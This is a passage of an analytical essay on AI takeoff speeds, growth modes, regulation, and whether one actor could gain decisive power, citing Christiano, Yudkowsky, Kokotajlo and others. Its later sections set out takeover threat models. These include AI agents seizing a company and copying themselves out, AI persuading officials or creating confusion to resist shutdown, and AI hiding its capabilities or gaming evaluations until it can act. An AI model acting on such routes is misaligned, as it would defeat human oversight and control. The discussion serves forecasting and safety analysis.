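Suppose 5% of the ideas would work and each test takes a month. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 14.5% of tests and waits about seven months on average for a success. A superintelligent one with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 90.5% of tests and waits a little over one month, so the work goes about six times as fast. If good ideas were much rarer, this advantage would approach, but never exceed, nine, the ratio of the two β values. Even a superintelligent researcher can't get a result in less than a month, because each test takes that long.

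The lower limit on waiting is more convincing than the ninefold cap. The cap depends entirely on the value assumed for human researchers, and with a β of 0.01 it would be ninetyfold. The model also allows only one test at a time, but a rich AI leader could run thousands. Luuk accepts that tests can be very quick in purely digital fields, so the limit on waiting does little to slow a software explosion.

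In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that experiments would slow AI-driven research, but still expect a century of technological progress within a decade. AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments. To allow for physical delays, they suppose that that much progress in a decade requires a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, and their conservative scenario provides a ten-million-fold increase.

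A footnote considers a less favourable case, in which most experiments must wait for earlier ones to finish and extra researchers soon have little to do. The ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their conclusion is then no longer clear. A century of progress in a decade would be a tenfold speed-up, much smaller than the jumps in Hanson's data, though they think far more is possible.

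Slow experiments probably delay the leader more than its followers, who can copy a finished design and skip the failed attempts. So if the next jump depends on new physical technology, experiments lengthen the gap between jumps more than they lengthen the co-option time, which gives the rest of the world a better chance to catch up.

### Where the law allows it

In *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson asks which places would gain most from a new growth mode. The place where the technology began would have an advantage, but he thinks people who work in technology exaggerate it. It matters more who has the inputs the new mode needs and who wants to buy its products, and both favour prosperous economies with a good balance of industries.

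Hanson suspects that flexible law may matter most. An economy that transforms itself within five years will soon run into rules written for the old one. Growth will start where new businesses can go ahead without permission, or where they can persuade a few officials to change the rules quickly and keep them changed, rather than where every small reform takes years of consultation. Hanson adds that local governments may have an advantage because their policies are easier to change. A reader pointed out that a firm commitment to keep the new rules eventually becomes another kind of inflexibility.

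Hanson offers no measurements, but factory construction times fit his argument. If companies started building one robot factory in China and another in the West on the same day, the Chinese factory might open more than a year earlier. An industry that doubles every year would double at least once in that time. Law is unlikely to be the only reason, because Chinese factories also have suppliers and customers nearby.

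Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial race. By Hanson's standard, these states are in a mixed position. Their rulers can change laws quickly, but the risk that they will reverse those changes might discourage anyone from building a factory that takes years to pay off, unless the ruler pays for it.

If the company with the best AI is in a country with slow-moving laws, it may have to build its factories abroad or sell its AI to people who can. Inventing the technology would then not be enough to keep the growth explosion at home.

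Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether regulation could prevent explosive growth altogether. Governments could limit the largest training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or use copyright law to restrict training data. But the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous, and as training gets cheaper, enforcement would need ever more surveillance. They expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but gave up in the 1840s after decades of smuggling. Binder similarly argues that governments compete, so if one American state bans the robots, the factories will go to another.

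These arguments show that regulation probably could not stop explosive growth for good, but delays still affect whether growth spreads to followers before the leader's next jump. Binder calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" next to our uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. But if the leader can jump again within months, a country that takes five years to approve its first automated factories would miss several jumps, even if it eventually approved everything.

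The same distinction applies to physical limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that cities and industry could cover dozens of times as much land as they do now. They also consider how fast investment can grow. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth of 30% a year would require twice the fastest pace on record. They judge each of these limits unlikely to block explosive growth. But an economy growing by 30% a year still takes more than two and a half years to double, which is slow compared with a leader whose software improves every few months.

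### The present pace

Chip production is already growing much faster than the world economy. The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is weak, and the industry may only be between generations of chips. The record size for a single data centre has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

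This pace is possible partly because the industry is still small. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares AI's power use to that of New York state. While AI uses so little of the world's energy, it can grow faster than the energy supply by taking a larger share, but it could not keep doing so once it was one of the main users. Money may run short before energy does. In June 2026, combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors to keep expanding at the same rate.

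Binder notes that people have also adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. This is encouraging for diffusion, but a company that uses a chatbot to write letters has not joined a faster growth mode, and any factories it has still grow at the old rate.

All of these figures are only a loose guide to the co-option time, because they describe the spread of AI within an economy that takes nearly two decades to double. No local jump has happened yet, so nobody can measure how quickly the rest of the world would join one. The spread could be faster after a jump, because AI and robots would help build the factories, or slower, because it would involve mines, power stations and farmland as well as chips.

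Robots are the best example of how misleading such trends can be. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production has been doubling every six months. At that rate, they would make 16 million in 2030. But Denain and Rivière found that most buyers want today's humanoids for research or publicity, since the machines can do little useful work. We can therefore learn almost nothing from current sales about how fast factories would buy robots that could replace their workers.

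## Whether decisive power requires the rest of the world's resources

Slow factories and slow-moving laws limit how fast anyone's output can grow, but they limit a leader's power only if power depends on output. Anyone who compares the gap between modes with the co-option time is assuming that it does. A leader that could disarm its rivals or take over their governments with the resources it already had would not need the rest of the world's.

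### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other strengths would allow it "complete world domination", as quoted by Forethought. The definition sets no minimum size for the actor's economy, so a company with 0.1% of world output qualifies if it can disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. A country that those weapons can still deter lacks a decisive strategic advantage, even if it produces 90% of world output.

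Military technology is the most familiar route to decisive power. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, starting with a few hundred soldiers and gathering local allies along the way. Daniel Kokotajlo cites this conquest to argue that an attacker with a modest technical edge can start small and use each gain to win the next. The share of the economy an attacker needs depends on the weapon. An army of drones requires factories, with the delays they involve, but a weapon that one laboratory could make does not.

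An AI could also gain decisive power by taking over computers. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a scenario from Paul Christiano in which a swarm of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the American government. This takes a lot of computing power, but the AI seizes most of it along the way. It gains resources by taking power, which reverses the order in the argument about growth modes.

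An AI could also work through people. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture in which Christiano said an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

Persuasion may be the cheapest route to decisive power. Kokotajlo imagines a single very clever AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. Running it for a year would cost $365 million, or about one part in 200,000 of world output in 2019. The AI might not need a faction if its main opponents are a small group of safety researchers. It would then only have to help convince officials that the existing precautions are good enough, which many respected people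 would already be telling them.

Nobody has carried out anything like these scenarios on the scale of a world power. People still run the power stations and data centres and could switch an AI off if they noticed the danger in time and agreed on what to do. But none of the scenarios requires most of the world's resources in advance.

### Power before growth

Kokotajlo used these possibilities to argue against judging an AI takeoff by economic growth. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both this point and a rise in world growth, each after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the same AI abilities cause both and that the delays are similar.

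AI seems likely to take longer to raise world economic growth than to increase military power. To raise growth, it has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established firms. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that a major technology such as the steam engine or the computer can even lower output at first, because reorganising around it is expensive. An AI that advises a general, by contrast, can be worth having at almost any price. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that military power rises while output hardly changes.

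One of Kokotajlo's scenarios closely resembles the condition about gaps. In it, AI tools speed up research so much that developers build several better generations by the time the first has raised world growth, and one of those later generations is enough for a takeover. Given the training and construction times cited earlier, between two and eight generations of AI could pass during construction of the first generation's robot factory.

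Christiano answers that AI products will have much shorter development times than older products, so companies could put each version to use, and speed up the economy, before a much better one appeared. This seems right for software that people can start using the same day, but less so for anything that requires a new factory.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European empires, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A critic objected that Europe was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.18% for the world. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. But the population of Spain, which conquered Mexico and Peru, grew by only 0.13% a year in the same period,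 more slowly than the world's. Population is a crude stand-in for output and the early figures are rough, but the Spanish case suggests that a country can conquer an empire without much growth at home.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he mainly expected world growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two reasons why growth might provide no warning. First, regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, but an AI doesn't need their approval to take over. Second, an AI may hide what it can do. If its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity, its best plan is to seem harmless for the year it takes to get there.

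The worry about hidden abilities has become less hypothetical. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to match what the evaluator seems to want.

Yudkowsky also thinks that smooth progress in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing, because its operators would catch it. A few more hours of development might let it hide everything, and then it could act.

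### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano expects more warning from the economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He argues that developers will have a slightly weaker AI before they have an extremely powerful one, and that the weaker one will already be enormously valuable. He also argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

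If he is right, governments will see the transformation coming, and developers can study AI slightly below human level before they have to control anything stronger. Power would also probably be spread among many companies and countries, since none of them would have the only useful AI.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is our own species. Human and chimpanzee brains are built in much the same way, but chimpanzees have less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a small change could improve it enormously. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares this to a company with brilliant products whose sales jump when it finally sets up the sales department it had forgotten. AI companies care about usefulness all the time, so there should be few such gains left for them to find.

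This answers the chimpanzee analogy well but the point about concealment less well, because steady progress in usefulness does not guarantee steady progress in what an AI can get away with.

The result of the doubling test also depends heavily on how fast AI output grows, even when that growth is smooth. The simple model used earlier, from *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, adds AI output to human output. The table extends this model to other AI growth rates, with human output doubling every 15 years.

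| Yearly growth of AI output | AI's share of world output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output over the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 3.3-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 49% | 2.3-fold | Slow |
| 4-fold | 32% | 1.8-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 11% | 1.3-fold | Fast |
| 4,096-fold (doubling monthly) | 0.02% | 1.2-fold | Fast |

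The takeoff changes from slow to fast when AI output grows about 3.4-fold a year. None of these cases involves a jump or a missing intermediate system. In the last case, AI makes up one part in 4,000 of the world economy a year before world output has doubled, and the four years before that look normal.

Christiano chose the limits so that a fast takeoff would break any plausible historical precedent, though AI Impacts found one clear exception when it checked past output. A more serious problem is that the test gives no result if world output never doubles in a year, perhaps because an AI takes over first or a victorious government halts growth. The test also ignores ownership. World output could double over four years while one company came to own nearly everything.

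Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as how many actors are competing, how varied their AI systems are, whether there have been alarming accidents and whether decision-makers understand the risk. A takeoff could be slow in all these ways while economic growth stayed ordinary.

### The forecasts in 2026

At the time of the 2021 debate, Christiano assigned a probability of about 30% to a fast takeoff and 10% to 20% to a world as strange as Yudkowsky's. Kokotajlo assigned about 70% to a fast takeoff.

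Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports his estimate for the next three years as roughly 50% if development goes as fast as possible. In the same lecture, Christiano defined a takeover without reference to output, as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots", with people unable to stop them.

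World output takes about 25 years to double. If superintelligence arrived within a year, it would come long before any four-year doubling. The takeoff could still count as slow if superintelligence then took several years to transform production, but by that time people might already have lost control. In that third of cases, Christiano's forecast is close to Yudkowsky's on whether growth would give a warning.

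Christiano's reasoning may have changed less than his timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the picture remarkably similar, apart from the timing, to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Weaker systems came first, as Christiano predicted, and businesses use them widely, but they have not yet produced unusual growth in world output. Patel asked Christiano why AI revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that the pace of AI progress had doubled.

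Kokotajlo has kept his view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he says AI is slightly more likely than not to automate all AI research in 2027, and that without a substantial slowdown people will probably lose control within a couple of years. Ege Erdil, his opponent in the discussion, gives a software intelligence explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes a round of revised forecasts after METR's report, as well as many sceptics.

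If Erdil's doubt is justified and no software explosion occurs, AI would improve gradually enough for factories and laws to adjust, and Christiano's original picture would look much more likely. If one does occur, the most important changes could happen inside a few data centres before any effect appeared in growth statistics.

### Whether one project can match the world

Bostrom's argument that a single project could quickly get far ahead relies on crossover, the point after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on his book, doubts that a project would reach crossover easily. Nearly every project gets most of what it needs from outside, including equipment, research and trained people. To reach crossover, a project would have to rival the whole world in producing useful inputs for itself. Grace notes that the effort going into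 particular projects often increases without their reaching that point.

Grace uses Google to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to matter. She adds that even very fast growth need not lead to crossover, since a huge project might still get most of its improvements through trade. The rest of the world would also be growing, particularly if it contained other AI projects.

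AI that does research feeds back into its own development much more strongly than a search engine does. Taken at face value, the speed-ups of 1.6 to 12 times quoted earlier imply that AI already supplies between 38% and 92% of the effective labour in AI development at the leading companies. These companies still get their chips, electricity and machinery from outside. According to Forethought, a company with a monopoly on the best AI would control almost all of the world's mental work, adjusted for quality, but very little of its physical capital.

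Grace's objection is therefore strong against a project that tries to outgrow the world economy and weaker against one that only has to improve its software. It is weaker still against a takeover that relies on a few skills. A member of her reading group pointed out that an AI might need to excel only at something like warfare or finance, and at outwitting anyone who tried to stop it.

### Resources nobody owns

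A leader might also outgrow the rest of the world without acquiring anyone else's holdings. Besides his argument from superexponential growth, Tom Davidson suggests in the Forethought essay that a country could claim unowned resources, such as the high seas and above all the sunlight that misses the Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Harnessing the rest could raise output about a billionfold if raw materials allowed it, and a country that controlled that energy would have more than 99.9% of all resources, even if everyone else kept everything they own today.

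Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim that much without already dominating the economy. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only about 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries foresaw what would happen if it took them all. But it might persuade those countries that it would respect their sovereignty, or the first country to reach the resources might be able to keep everyone else out.

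Using the energy would take a long time. A country with 25% of world output would need 32 doublings to reach a billion times today's world output. Others would have decades to copy its spacecraft if its output doubled every year, but less than three years if it doubled every month. The country could claim territory much earlier, but only if it could defend territory it was not yet using.

Space may matter more for keeping a lead than for gaining one. Suppose better technology has given a country 90% of world output. Once its technology approaches physical limits, other countries catch up and its share falls. But if it has meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, its share stays near 90% even after everyone has the same technology. Davidson's argument then doesn't depend on the first country to reach space having a special advantage, since each country could claim resources in proportion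 to its output.

### From output to power

The condition about gaps predicts only whether the leader's lead in output over everyone else will grow. Several other things must also be true for that lead to give the leader decisive power.

The leader has to control its own AI and keep it from being stolen. Christiano thinks it quite likely that developers would lose control during a rapid intelligence explosion, in which case the leading company would not benefit. Patel reports that Christiano also fears China could steal a superintelligence from a badly secured American company in the middle of the explosion.

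Other governments have to let the leader's growth continue. Davidson sets aside the possibility that they would intervene by force, but notes that a government would have strong security reasons to stop even one of its own companies from acquiring so much industry. The leader also has to be able to turn its output into control. A country that made nine tenths of the world's goods would have great influence over a nuclear-armed rival but might still be unable to give that rival orders.

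One actor can gain decisive power even if the condition fails. We can infer shared power from widely shared growth only if we assume that nobody can use weapons, computers or persuasion to win with few resources. That assumption looks doubtful if one actor's AI is far better than everyone else's, even briefly.

The rest of the world has less catching up to do, though, to counter routes to decisive power that take few resources. A few governments or companies need AI good enough to detect an attack and defend against it, and the chips to run it, but most factories do not have to join the new growth mode. Catching up might take about as long as open-weight models now take to match the best closed ones, roughly three to ten months, instead of the five years assumed for most of the world's resources. Even that could be too slow if the leader makes its next jump in software after three months.
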